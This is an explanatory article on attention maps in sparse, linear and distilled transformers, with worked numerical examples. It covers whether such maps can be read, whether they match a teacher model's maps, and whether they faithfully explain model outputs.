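# Attention maps in sparse and linear transformers: can people still read them, and does distillation from a full-attention teacher preserve what they show?

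## What is an attention map, and what do sparse and linear attention do to it?

An attention map is a table of weights inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The map shows how much each token draws on every other token when the network updates its internal description of the text. Each row belongs to one token, and in the standard design the weights in a row add up to one. A row therefore seems to show which words mattered for that token, so people read attention maps for clues to what a model is doing.

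The table takes a lot of computation because its size grows with the square of the text's length. Developers reduce this computation in two main ways. Sparse attention makes most of the weights exactly zero, or skips most of the comparisons between tokens. Linear attention changes the formula for the weights so that the network can get its result without computing the table. Both change what people can inspect. Developers also often make a sparse or linear model by training it to imitate one with the full table, and it isn't obvious how much of the original's map the new model preserves.

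An attention map may be easy to read, match the teacher model's map, or correctly show what the model's output depended on. It may have any one of these properties without the other two, but discussions of these maps tend to conflate them.

### From tokens to weights

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, and attention is the step that moves information between tokens. A layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters and its own attention map. A head turns each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys, and the values are the content it moves between tokens.

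To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query q with the key kᵢ of each available token i and scales the result by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors:

sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

The softmax function then turns these scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

o = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

The weights αᵢ for one query are one row of the attention map. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so half of the map is empty.

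In the text "Maria lost her", with each word treated as a token, the row for "her" might have scores of 1 for "Maria", 0.5 for "lost" and 0 for "her" itself. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which sum to 1.01 because of rounding. If each value is simplified to a single number, 10 for "Maria", 20 for "lost" and 30 for "her", the head's output is 16.8 using the unrounded weights.

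Softmax gives every available token some weight in the map, even an irrelevant one, because an exponential is never zero. All the weights also share one denominator, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. In *Softmax Linear Attention*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this global competition and credit it with full attention's ability to put nearly all its weight on a few tokens.

The same formula scores every query against every available key, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. At 128,000 tokens, a common length in the training of current models, one head's map has more than eight billion entries. At one million tokens, the limit given in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, it would have half a trillion. While writing, the model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and this store grows with every new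 token (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*).

DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers with 128 heads each, which makes 7,808 maps for a single text, and nobody reads them all. The column labels also become less literal in deeper layers. After the first layer, the vector at "her" contains information from "Maria" and "lost", so from then on the column label "her" refers to a position in the text, not the content of one word.

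### Sparse attention

The simplest sparse design is a fixed window, in which each token can draw only on itself and the few tokens just before it. With a window of two, "her" can draw only on "lost" and itself. Softmax over their scores of 0.5 and 0 gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38. "Maria", which had the highest score under full attention, gets zero because the head never compares it with "her". Working models use wider windows, but these are still small compared with the text. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, used a window of 128 tokens in their experiments, following the open-weight models GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2.5.

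Learned top-k selection lets the choice of tokens depend on the text. For each query, a selector scores the earlier tokens and keeps the k best, and the head applies ordinary softmax to those alone. If k is 2 and the selector ranks the tokens in the same order as the head's own scores, it keeps "Maria" and "lost", which get weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and drops "her". Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, describe this as the approach that recent production models have taken. The best-documented case is DeepSeek Sparse Attention, where a small added network called an indexer picks 2,048 tokens for each query. For the last token of a 128,000-token text, that is about 1.6% of the tokens full attention would cover. All the heads in a layer share one selection, so their maps have zeros in the same places.

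*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that selection cuts the computation in the main attention from the order of L² to the order of L·k, where L is the number of tokens. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but each score takes much less computation.

A third design leaves the comparisons alone and replaces softmax with a function that can output exact zeros. The best known is sparsemax, which André Martins and Ramón Astudillo proposed in 2016. It returns the set of weights closest to the raw scores, in ordinary squared distance, among all sets that are non-negative and add up to one. The solution has a simple form:

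pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the number that makes the weights add up to one. In the example, the two highest scores sum to 1.5, which is 0.5 too much, so τ is 0.25. Subtracting it from each score leaves 0.75 for "Maria" and 0.25 for "lost". The score of "her" is 0, which is below the threshold, so its weight is exactly zero. Sparsemax needs all the scores to find τ, so on its own it saves none of the quadratic comparisons. Its appeal for interpretation is that each row has fewer nonzero entries to read.

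A zero in a sparse map can mean three different things, which look identical on a plot. Under sparsemax, it means the head's score for the two tokens was too low. Under top-k selection, it means a separate network ranked the token too low, though the head itself might have scored it higher. Under a fixed window, it means the tokens are too far apart, regardless of their relevance.

### Linear attention

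Linear attention goes after the softmax itself. It passes queries and keys through a feature map φ, a function that turns each of them into a new vector, and uses the product of the two feature vectors where softmax uses an exponential:

wᵢ = φ(q)·φ(kᵢ) / Σⱼ φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)

If the feature products in the example are 1, 0.5 and 0, their sum is 1.5, and dividing each product by that sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

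This looks like a small change, and the saving comes from a rearrangement that softmax doesn't allow. The query appears in every term of the weighted sum, so the network can take it outside:

Σᵢ (φ(q)·φ(kᵢ)) vᵢ = φ(q) · Σᵢ φ(kᵢ) vᵢ

The sum on the right contains no query, so the network can add to a running total token by token and use the same total for whatever query comes next.

For example, the products above result if φ(q) is (1, 0) and the three keys have features (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Multiplying each key's features by its value and adding gives a running total of (20, 40), where the first slot is 10 + 10 + 0 and the second is 0 + 10 + 30. A second running total, of the key features alone, is (1.5, 1.5). Because φ(q) is (1, 0), only the first slot of each total is used, and 20 divided by 1.5 is 13.3. The weights 0.67, 0.33 and 0 would have given the same result, but the network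 never computed a weight for "Maria".

The running total stays the same size however long the text gets, so total computation grows in proportion to length. According to Tan and colleagues, the network loses direct access to individual past tokens. It also no longer produces an attention map while it runs. A researcher can still compute one afterwards, called the implicit attention matrix, by multiplying every query's features with every key's, but the computation for that analysis grows with the square of the length.

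The weight for "her" is zero in this example only because of the chosen features. If the feature map's outputs were all positive, no weight would be zero, and linear maps tend to be flatter than softmax maps. Many versions of linear attention also leave out the denominator, so their rows need not add up to one.

Most linear layers in current use also have a gate or decay that shrinks the running total before each new token is added. RetNet, an early design, uses a fixed factor. If that factor were 0.5, the contribution of "Maria" would have shrunk twice by the time the network reached "her", and that of "lost" once. Their raw weights of 1 and 0.5 would both become 0.25. Later designs compute the gate from the text itself. Liu and colleagues treat such gates as a form of position bias, meaning that part of a token's weight reflects how far back it is. A map computed from queries and keys without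 the gate would be wrong.

| Method | "Maria" | "lost" | "her" | Head's output | Growth in cost with length L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (full attention) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 16.8 | L² |
| Fixed window of 2 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 23.8 | L × window |
| Top-2 selection | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 13.8 | L × k, plus the selector |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 12.5 | L² |
| Linear, no decay | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 13.3 | L |

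### Which models use cheaper attention

Few high-scoring open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still use full attention in every layer. Tan and colleagues compared eleven of them as of September 22, 2026, and only one, K2-Horizon, used full attention throughout.

Five of the eleven models contain linear layers: Moonshot's Kimi K3, three of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. All five have roughly three linear layers for every layer of another type. Another five use sparse or compressed attention. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 60 window layers and 10 full ones, MiniMax-M3 uses learned block selection in 57 of its 60 layers, and GLM-5.3 uses DeepSeek's top-k design. Two DeepSeek-V4 models compress earlier tokens before attending to them, so a column in one of their maps can stand for a group of tokens.

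Each of the eleven keeps some layers that can reach individual tokens, so none is fully linear. Raschka's wider count in *Attention Mechanism Distribution* fits this pattern. Of 101 model descriptions, 27 mix window layers with full ones, 15 pair linear-type layers with attention layers, and only one has no attention layers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that the full-attention layers of a mixed model do most of the retrieval, which means looking up a specific item from earlier in the text. If that holds in general, a mixed model still has an ordinary softmax map for the behaviour people most often want to trace.

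A hybrid model may not have any full-attention layers. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers. Moonshot released the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. That model keeps the linear layers but replaces all 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek-style sparse ones, Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Each query in the sparse layers can draw on at most 2,048 positions, so no layer of the model computes a complete softmax map on any text longer than that.

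### Teachers, students and KL divergence

Developers can start from a model that already works and train a more efficient one to imitate it, rather than training the efficient one from scratch. This is called distillation. The original model is the teacher and the new one is the student.

In output distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's next-word probabilities, such as how likely each word in the vocabulary is to follow "Maria lost her". In attention distillation, training pushes each row of weights in the student's attention map towards the same row in the teacher's. DeepSeek trains its indexer this way, with the main model's attention as the target. Developers can also combine these methods, or train the student to match the vectors that pass between the teacher's layers.

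All of them need a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher's probabilities p and a student's probabilities q (here a list of weights, no longer a query vector) it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two lists are equal and positive otherwise. If the teacher's row is the softmax row from the example (0.51, 0.31 and 0.19) and the student puts a third of its weight on each word, the three terms are about 0.212, −0.025 and −0.108, and the divergence is 0.078. Attention distillation would adjust the student's parameters to reduce this divergence. The divergence is also one way to report map fidelity, meaning how closely a student's map matches the teacher's.

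The order of the two lists matters most when the student is sparse. Suppose the student's row is the sparsemax one, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The teacher gives "her" a weight of 0.19 where the student gives it zero, so the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. With the lists swapped, the divergence is 0.24. A developer who wants exact zeros in the student therefore has to swap the order, choose another measure, or compare the two rows only on the tokens that the student keeps, as DeepSeek did once it switched on sparse selection.

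KL divergence can also guide the student's design. KL-Guided Layer Selection, one of the conversion methods that Tan and colleagues review, first distils a softmax model into a linear student. It then puts softmax attention back in one layer at a time and measures how much the divergence between teacher and student falls. The size of the fall estimates how much that layer needs softmax.

A student can match its teacher's outputs without matching its maps, as the running example shows. The teacher's head produced 16.8 from weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A student's head with weights of 0.66 on "Maria", 0 on "lost" and 0.34 on "her" produces 6.6 + 10.2, which is also 16.8, yet its map shows no use of "lost". Real values are vectors with perhaps a hundred entries, so such a coincidence is harder to produce in a three-word text, but it is easy in a long one. Once the text has at least two more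 tokens than a value vector has entries, infinitely many different rows give the head exactly the same output.

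## When does an attention map explain what a model did?

If many different rows of attention weights lead to the same output, the row a model uses may reveal little about why it gave that output. This problem affects full-attention teachers as well as their students, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether full attention maps explain what models do. A student that copies its teacher's map can preserve at most whatever explanation the map contained.

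The question is hard partly because "explain" has two senses. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, follow Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg in calling an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a model rates film reviews as negative whenever they name a certain director. A map with all its weight on the director's name would be faithful, though most readers would find it unconvincing. A map with its weight on "boring" would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would mislead anyone checking the model for faults.

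### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against reading attention weights as explanations. They mainly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and updates a running state as it goes. Theirs read each text in both directions. The network produced a vector for each word, and a single attention layer weighted those vectors for the final decision, so each text had one row of weights. The tasks ranged from rating film reviews to spotting diabetes in hospital notes.

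"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared attention's ranking of words with rankings from two other measures: gradients, which measure how sharply the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Attention's average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 with gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 with leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and the class. Jain and Wallace conceded that irrelevant words could add noise to such rankings, but the same noise should have reduced the agreement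 between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and those two agreed considerably better on all but one dataset.

Replacing the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately raised the correlation with gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84. The recurrent network may therefore have lowered the correlation, because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

Next they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and found that the output often barely changed, even where one word had held a large share of the weight. Then they searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model's weight was on "waste". An alternative set put it on "was", and the output was 0.01 both times.

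Jain and Wallace measured the distance between rows with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the mean of the KL divergences from each row to the average of the two rows. Even when a row contains zeros, the JSD can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. The softmax and sparsemax rows for "Maria lost her", whose KL divergence was infinite in one direction, have a JSD of 0.078. For many of their texts, Jain and Wallace found alternative rows with a JSD close to the maximum. The exception was hospital notes that indicated diabetes, where a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis and moving the weight off them changed the prediction.

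Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, whereas no model had produced the alternative weights. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. The search ran separately for each text, which made alternatives too easy to find. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could vary 179 weights while keeping a single output number steady.

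The simplest of their own tests was to fix all attention weights to be equal and retrain the model. On the AG News topic data, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The learned weights contributed almost nothing there, so shuffling them could hardly affect the results. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test gave a recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore carried some information about which words matter, and a different model could use it.

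The test that bears most on distillation trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while pushing its attention away. The training objective was

loss = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(α′‖α)

where TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions ŷ′ and ŷ, α′ and α are their attention rows, and λ sets how hard training pushes the rows apart. On film reviews one such model matched the original's accuracy, with predictions that differed by 0.014 on average, and its rows had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original's. So a working model with nearly the same outputs and quite different maps does exist. It was harder to get than Jain and Wallace's results suggested, and on three of four datasets weights from models trained this way were poor guides for the simpler network.

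When λ is zero, nothing in the objective pushes the two models' attention maps apart, and training is a form of output distillation between models of the same design. In these small models, the maps then mostly matched, with row JSDs between 0.04 and 0.10 on the four datasets. These results don't show whether the maps would match if the student used a different attention mechanism.

Later work found limits to how freely the weights can vary. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the trained-adversary method failed to produce different weights in question answering and sentence inference. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that when a recurrent model was also trained to predict masked words, shuffling its attention usually hurt performance more. On one newsgroup dataset, the drop in score grew from 14 points to 66.

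Neither side of the dispute showed that attention always explains a prediction or never does. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves thought that their trained adversaries should make anyone looking for the one true explanation in a map more cautious. The main experiments of 2019 also didn't test transformers, which have many layers and heads and so more places where a map can fail to reflect the model's computation.

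### Plausible maps that are not faithful

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) measured both properties on the same models, which had to decide what one party in a news sentence feels about another. One version of the model learned its attention in the ordinary way. The other used a form of attention distillation with human annotators as the teacher, adding a training term for the KL divergence between the model's attention row and the words the annotators had marked as the reason for the label.

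Crowd workers gave about 700 judgements on maps from the ordinary and human-guided versions. They called the ordinary attention sensible 87.9% of the time and the human-guided attention 93.3%. In direct comparisons, they preferred the human-guided map 34.7% of the time and the ordinary map 18.0%, and rated the rest as ties.

To check faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and noted which one lowered the model's confidence most. They then added up the attention weight on all the words weighted more heavily than that one. For a random map, this sum would be about 0.5 of the total. For the human-guided map it was 0.688, so the map was worse than chance at identifying the word the model relied on most, though people had found it sensible more than nine times out of ten.

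The same training worked on their other dataset, which records whether one thing is good or bad for another. It cut the weight needed on correct predictions from 0.78 to 0.10. They think this is probably because annotators of that dataset marked fewer than two words per example on average, while the marked phrases in the first dataset were longer and included words the model didn't need. Training a model's attention towards a good target can therefore make the attention faithful, but a good match with the target doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

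### Why a large weight can mislead

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested how well attention maps explain predictions as deeper layers mix information from different words. Their six-layer transformer had to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a blank and compared the change in the prediction with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In their examples, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer, which they attributed to every position carrying similar information by then.

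Value vectors also differ in size, and an attention map doesn't show this. In the running example, softmax gives "Maria" the largest weight, 0.51, but "Maria" contributes least to the output because its value is only 10. It contributes 5.1 of the total 16.8, while "lost" contributes 6.1 and "her" 5.6.

In 2020, Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, which corrects for this. But weights are also never negative, so they can't show when a word counts against the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the most attention and checked whether the model's confidence rose, which would mean that input had been working against the answer. Confidence rose for 28% of news texts, 31% of Yelp reviews and 40% of questions about images. The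 score that includes value length did about as badly as raw attention, since it can't be negative either. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, lowered the three rates to 3%, 2% and 6%.

Language models also put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a 15-billion-parameter model gave it 46.7% of all attention, averaged across layers, and 83% in one layer. The usual explanation is that softmax weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, weight placed there adds almost nothing to the output. A reader could easily mistake the bright first column in such a map for a sign that the token's content mattered.

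Qiu and colleagues added a gate that multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. The gate can shut off a head whose output isn't needed, and the first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%. The gated model's attention map looks more informative, but it doesn't show the gate values, which also affect what each head contributes. Those values averaged 0.116, so a bright cell may belong to a head whose output the gate has nearly shut off.

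### Attention rollout

Because of the mixing between layers, Abnar and Zuidema proposed tracing attention back to the original words. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the heads in each layer to get one map W. A transformer layer adds the attention output to the token's existing vector, so rollout assumes that half of each token's content stays in place:

A = ½W + ½I

Here I is the identity matrix, a table in which every token has all its weight on itself. Rollout then multiplies these tables from the last layer down to the first:

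R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Each entry of R adds up all the routes by which a word's content could have reached a position.

Suppose a model has two layers with the same average map. "Maria" gives all its weight to itself, "lost" gives 0.6 to "Maria" and 0.4 to itself, and "her" gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three words in order. With the half that stays in place, the row for "lost" becomes 0.3 and 0.7, and the row for "her" becomes 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6. After the second layer, "Maria" gets 0.25 directly in the row for "her", plus 0.15 × 0.3 through "lost" and 0.6 × 0.25 through "her", for a total of 0.445. In the same row, "lost" gets 0.195 and "her" gets 0.36.

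In the verb experiment, the final-layer correlation with the blanking scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. In a similar comparison with gradients, on a pretrained model that rated sentiment, the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout was still better, but neither map would be much use as an explanation there.

In models that generate text, rollout is biased towards the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so it keeps everything attributed to it, while every other token passes some of its share to earlier tokens at each layer. With ten layers like those in the example, "Maria" would end up with 96% of the row for "her". Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and advised correcting for it before using rollout on such models. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model, and the adapted version produced artefacts at the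 last two patches of an image, possibly also because attention runs in only one direction. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that suppresses tokens and measures the effect.

The rows of R can also become more similar with depth. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, found this in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry. Once the rows are nearly equal, rollout still ranks the inputs overall but no longer shows which token drew on which. The pattern isn't evidence that the model has learned anything, because multiplying such tables together can produce it. Biccari and colleagues use rollout as a diagnostic of how attention could pass content along. They decline to call it a faithful or causal explanation because it omits the value vectors and all the processing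 between attention layers.

Rollout also doesn't depend on the model's answer. In an image classifier, it estimates each patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). Reading R as shares also requires rows that are non-negative and add up to one, which many linear attention layers don't produce.

### Removing inputs in order of importance

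A removal test checks a map against the model's behaviour. The tester ranks the words by attention weight, deletes the top one, runs the model again and records whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the tester keeps deleting words in ranked order until it does. With a good ranking, the decision changes after few deletions. For a language model, the tester can record the probability of the next word instead.

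Chrysostomou and Aletras ran this test on five types of text encoder, including the transformer BERT, and five datasets. Deleting the word with the most attention changed the decision in only 8.4% of cases with one common form of attention and 5.4% with another. Deleting the word with the highest attention times gradient instead raised these figures to 11.7% and 8.2%. The low figures are hard to interpret on their own, because if a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either may change nothing even though the model uses both. Comparing rankings is therefore more informative than looking at one ranking's figure alone, and the comparison should always include a random ranking.

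Removing a word also makes a text unlike those the model trained on, so the output may change because the grammar is broken. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the results of deleting the token, replacing it with a mask symbol, and keeping it but setting its attention weight to zero. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one method, but it can't remove the problem. Even without this problem, the result would show only that the output depended on the word, which may have had its effect through a different head from the one whose map a person is reading.

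### Activation patching

Activation patching tests individual parts of a model using two texts that differ in one relevant respect, such as "Maria lost the keys, so" and "Peter lost the keys, so". The model should continue the first with "she" and the second with "he".

The researcher runs the model on both texts and stores what each component computes. The researcher then runs the model on the Peter text again, but replaces one component's result, for example one head's output at the last token, with the stored result from the Maria text. Suppose the score for "she" minus the score for "he" was 3 on the Maria text and −3 on the Peter text, and the patch raises the Peter figure to 1.5. The patch has then restored 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75%, which is evidence that the head carries information about who lost the keys.

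To test a map directly, the researcher can copy only the head's row of attention weights from one text's run into the other's, keeping the original values. If the output doesn't change, the weights don't explain the difference between the model's outputs on the two texts, though the values may. A linear layer doesn't store such a row. The researcher can instead patch its output or running total, but this tests the layer, not any map later derived from it.

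Patching gives the strongest causal evidence of these methods, and researchers use it to find circuits, including in models with sparse attention. But its results are specific to the chosen pair of texts. The Maria and Peter texts both contain the word "lost", so comparing them shows little about whether the model needs that word. Another head may also take over when a patch disturbs the first, so a head that normally matters appears to do nothing. And mixing two texts in one run can put the model in a state it would never reach in a normal run.

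### Map fidelity

Map fidelity compares two models and doesn't test whether either map is faithful. To measure it, a researcher runs the teacher and the student on the same text, pairs their heads or averages the heads in each layer, and computes a divergence such as KL or JSD between matching rows. The score is the average over many rows and texts.

The first token can distort this score badly. Suppose a teacher's row gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to "Maria" and 0.02 to "lost", and the student's row gives 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The rows rank the two words in opposite order, but the match looks excellent because the JSD is only 0.019, on a scale that goes up to 0.69. If we remove the first token and rescale the other weights to add up to one, the JSD is 0.19, ten times as large.

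A fidelity score also needs a baseline, because two models of the same design can have different maps even when they train on the same data. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of their recurrent model from different random starting values. The copies had very similar attention on short film-review sentences, but their attention varied widely on hospital notes from patients without diabetes. If a student's map differs from its teacher's no more than the map of a teacher retrained from a different random start would, the student has arguably lost nothing. The same difference would be a real loss on a task where maps barely change between training runs.

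Two heads with identical attention maps can still compute different things. If the student had the teacher's softmax weights for "Maria lost her" but values of 30, 20 and 10 instead of 10, 20 and 30, its head would output 23.2 instead of 16.8, and "Maria" would contribute the most to the output instead of the least.

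## Do exact zeros make attention weights better explanations of the input?

Softmax gives every word some weight, so a reader has to decide which weights are too small to matter. Exact zeros seem to remove that decision. If only three words in a film review have nonzero weights, only those three seem able to have affected the rating. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) gave this as one reason to use sparsemax, which could make a model more interpretable by identifying which variables might be relevant to a decision. In a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, sparsemax performed about as well as softmax, and its attention was more compact. This doesn't show whether the words that kept their weight were the ones that mattered.

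The argument also has a gap. The attention layer weights vectors from the encoder, an earlier part of the network, and each vector can already mix information from several words. In "Maria lost her", a weight of zero on "Maria" removes the vector at that word, but information about "Maria" may still reach the output through the vector at "lost".

Sparsemax has no setting for how many zeros it produces. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, added one in a function called sparsegen. In its simplest form, it divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax:

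sparsegen(s) = sparsemax(s / (1 − λ)), with λ < 1

A larger λ spreads the scores further apart, so more of them fall below the threshold. If "Maria", "lost" and "her" have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, a λ of −1 halves the scores and gives weights of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. A λ of 0 gives the sparsemax row, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A λ of 0.5 doubles the scores and puts all the weight on "Maria".

Laha and colleagues tried sparsegen in translation and summarisation models and found that a larger λ made the heatmaps "crisper and hence more interpretable", meaning that each row had fewer active columns. This describes how a map looks, and a crisp map can still highlight the wrong words.

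### Words and the vectors at their positions

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of IMDb film reviews, the sentiment of shorter reviews from the SST dataset, and the topic of newsgroup posts from 20News. The experiments used two encoders, a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) and a transformer with two layers of one head each. As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, a single attention layer weighted the encoder's vectors for the classification.

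They first measured how many words influence each of those vectors. For each vector, they computed how strongly its length responds to a small change in each word's input, and rescaled the results into shares that sum to 1. They then took the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the influence is spread, and divided it by its maximum possible value. The result is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence. For example, three words with shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 would give 0.51.

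On IMDb, the transformer's average was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a review of average length (179 tokens), equal influence from about 52 words would produce the first value, and from about 42 words the second. One nonzero weight can therefore bring in information from dozens of words.

Next, Meister and colleagues compared the attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, the two importance measures from the 2019 dispute. They computed both measures for the words and for the encoder's vectors. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention and the gradient scores.

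| Encoder and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

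Sparsemax made attention a better guide to which vectors mattered in five of the six rows. Some of that gain follows from arithmetic, since a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted sum. The results for words were mixed. With the leave-one-out scores included, the correlation fell in seven of twelve comparisons and rose in five, and the average fell only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.34.

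The clearest evidence against sparsity comes from a single dataset, IMDb. Meister and colleagues trained models on it with a range of λ values and found that the correlation between attention and word importance fell as λ rose. They interpreted this cautiously because neither of their importance measures is a ground truth. Still, they concluded that nobody should believe sparse attention makes models more interpretable without concrete reasons, and that their preliminary experiments offered none.

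They suggest that when training pushes attention onto fewer positions, the encoder may respond by spreading information across positions. They support this with an analogy to the adversarial models of 2019. Freezing the rest of the IMDb BiLSTM and pushing only its attention weights away from the original ones reduced accuracy to 0.76. Training a whole new model under the same pressure kept accuracy at 0.90, although its weights were almost as different from the original's as they could be (a JSD of 0.67). The new model had presumably learned to encode the information at the positions it now attended to.

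The entropy figures give little support to this guess about sparsity, though it is reasonable. If sparsemax made the encoder mix words more, the influence on each vector should have been more spread out than with softmax, but it was slightly less spread out in five of six cases. The figures are averages that include positions the attention layer ignores, so the few vectors it does use may still have become more mixed.

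### A sign that contradicts the text

One of the 2021 results contradicts Meister and colleagues' description of it. They used entropy to measure how widely importance for the final prediction was spread over the words. If sparse attention identified a small set of influential words, this entropy should fall as λ rises. The reported correlations between λ and entropy are negative for both encoders on all three datasets, ranging from −0.409 for the transformer on 20News to −0.935 for the BiLSTM on IMDb. These correlations mean that entropy tends to fall as sparsity increases, but they write that it rises.

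The numbers and the sentence can't both be right. A larger λ means sparser attention, as Meister and colleagues explain when they introduce sparsegen, so a negative correlation means that entropy falls as attention gets sparser. The conference version of their paper has the same six numbers and the same sentence.

If the numbers are right and the sentence is wrong, sparser attention was correlated with importance concentrated on fewer words, as its supporters had hoped. One of the arguments against their view then becomes evidence for it, though weak evidence, because a correlation shows how consistent a trend is, not how large. The entropy stayed high at every setting, so even the sparsest models didn't rely on a small set of words that a reader could pick out. The comparison between words and vectors also still holds, because it doesn't involve λ.

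The mistake could instead be in the sign of λ in the calculation. The sentence would then be right, but the falling curve on IMDb, which also depends on λ, might be affected. The softmax and sparsemax results provide a partial check. On IMDb, the correlation between attention and word importance was lower with sparsemax in three of four comparisons, and in the fourth it rose only from 0.20 to 0.21. So the decline on IMDb is probably real, but the other two datasets don't show a consistent decline.

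### Guessing the classifier's decision

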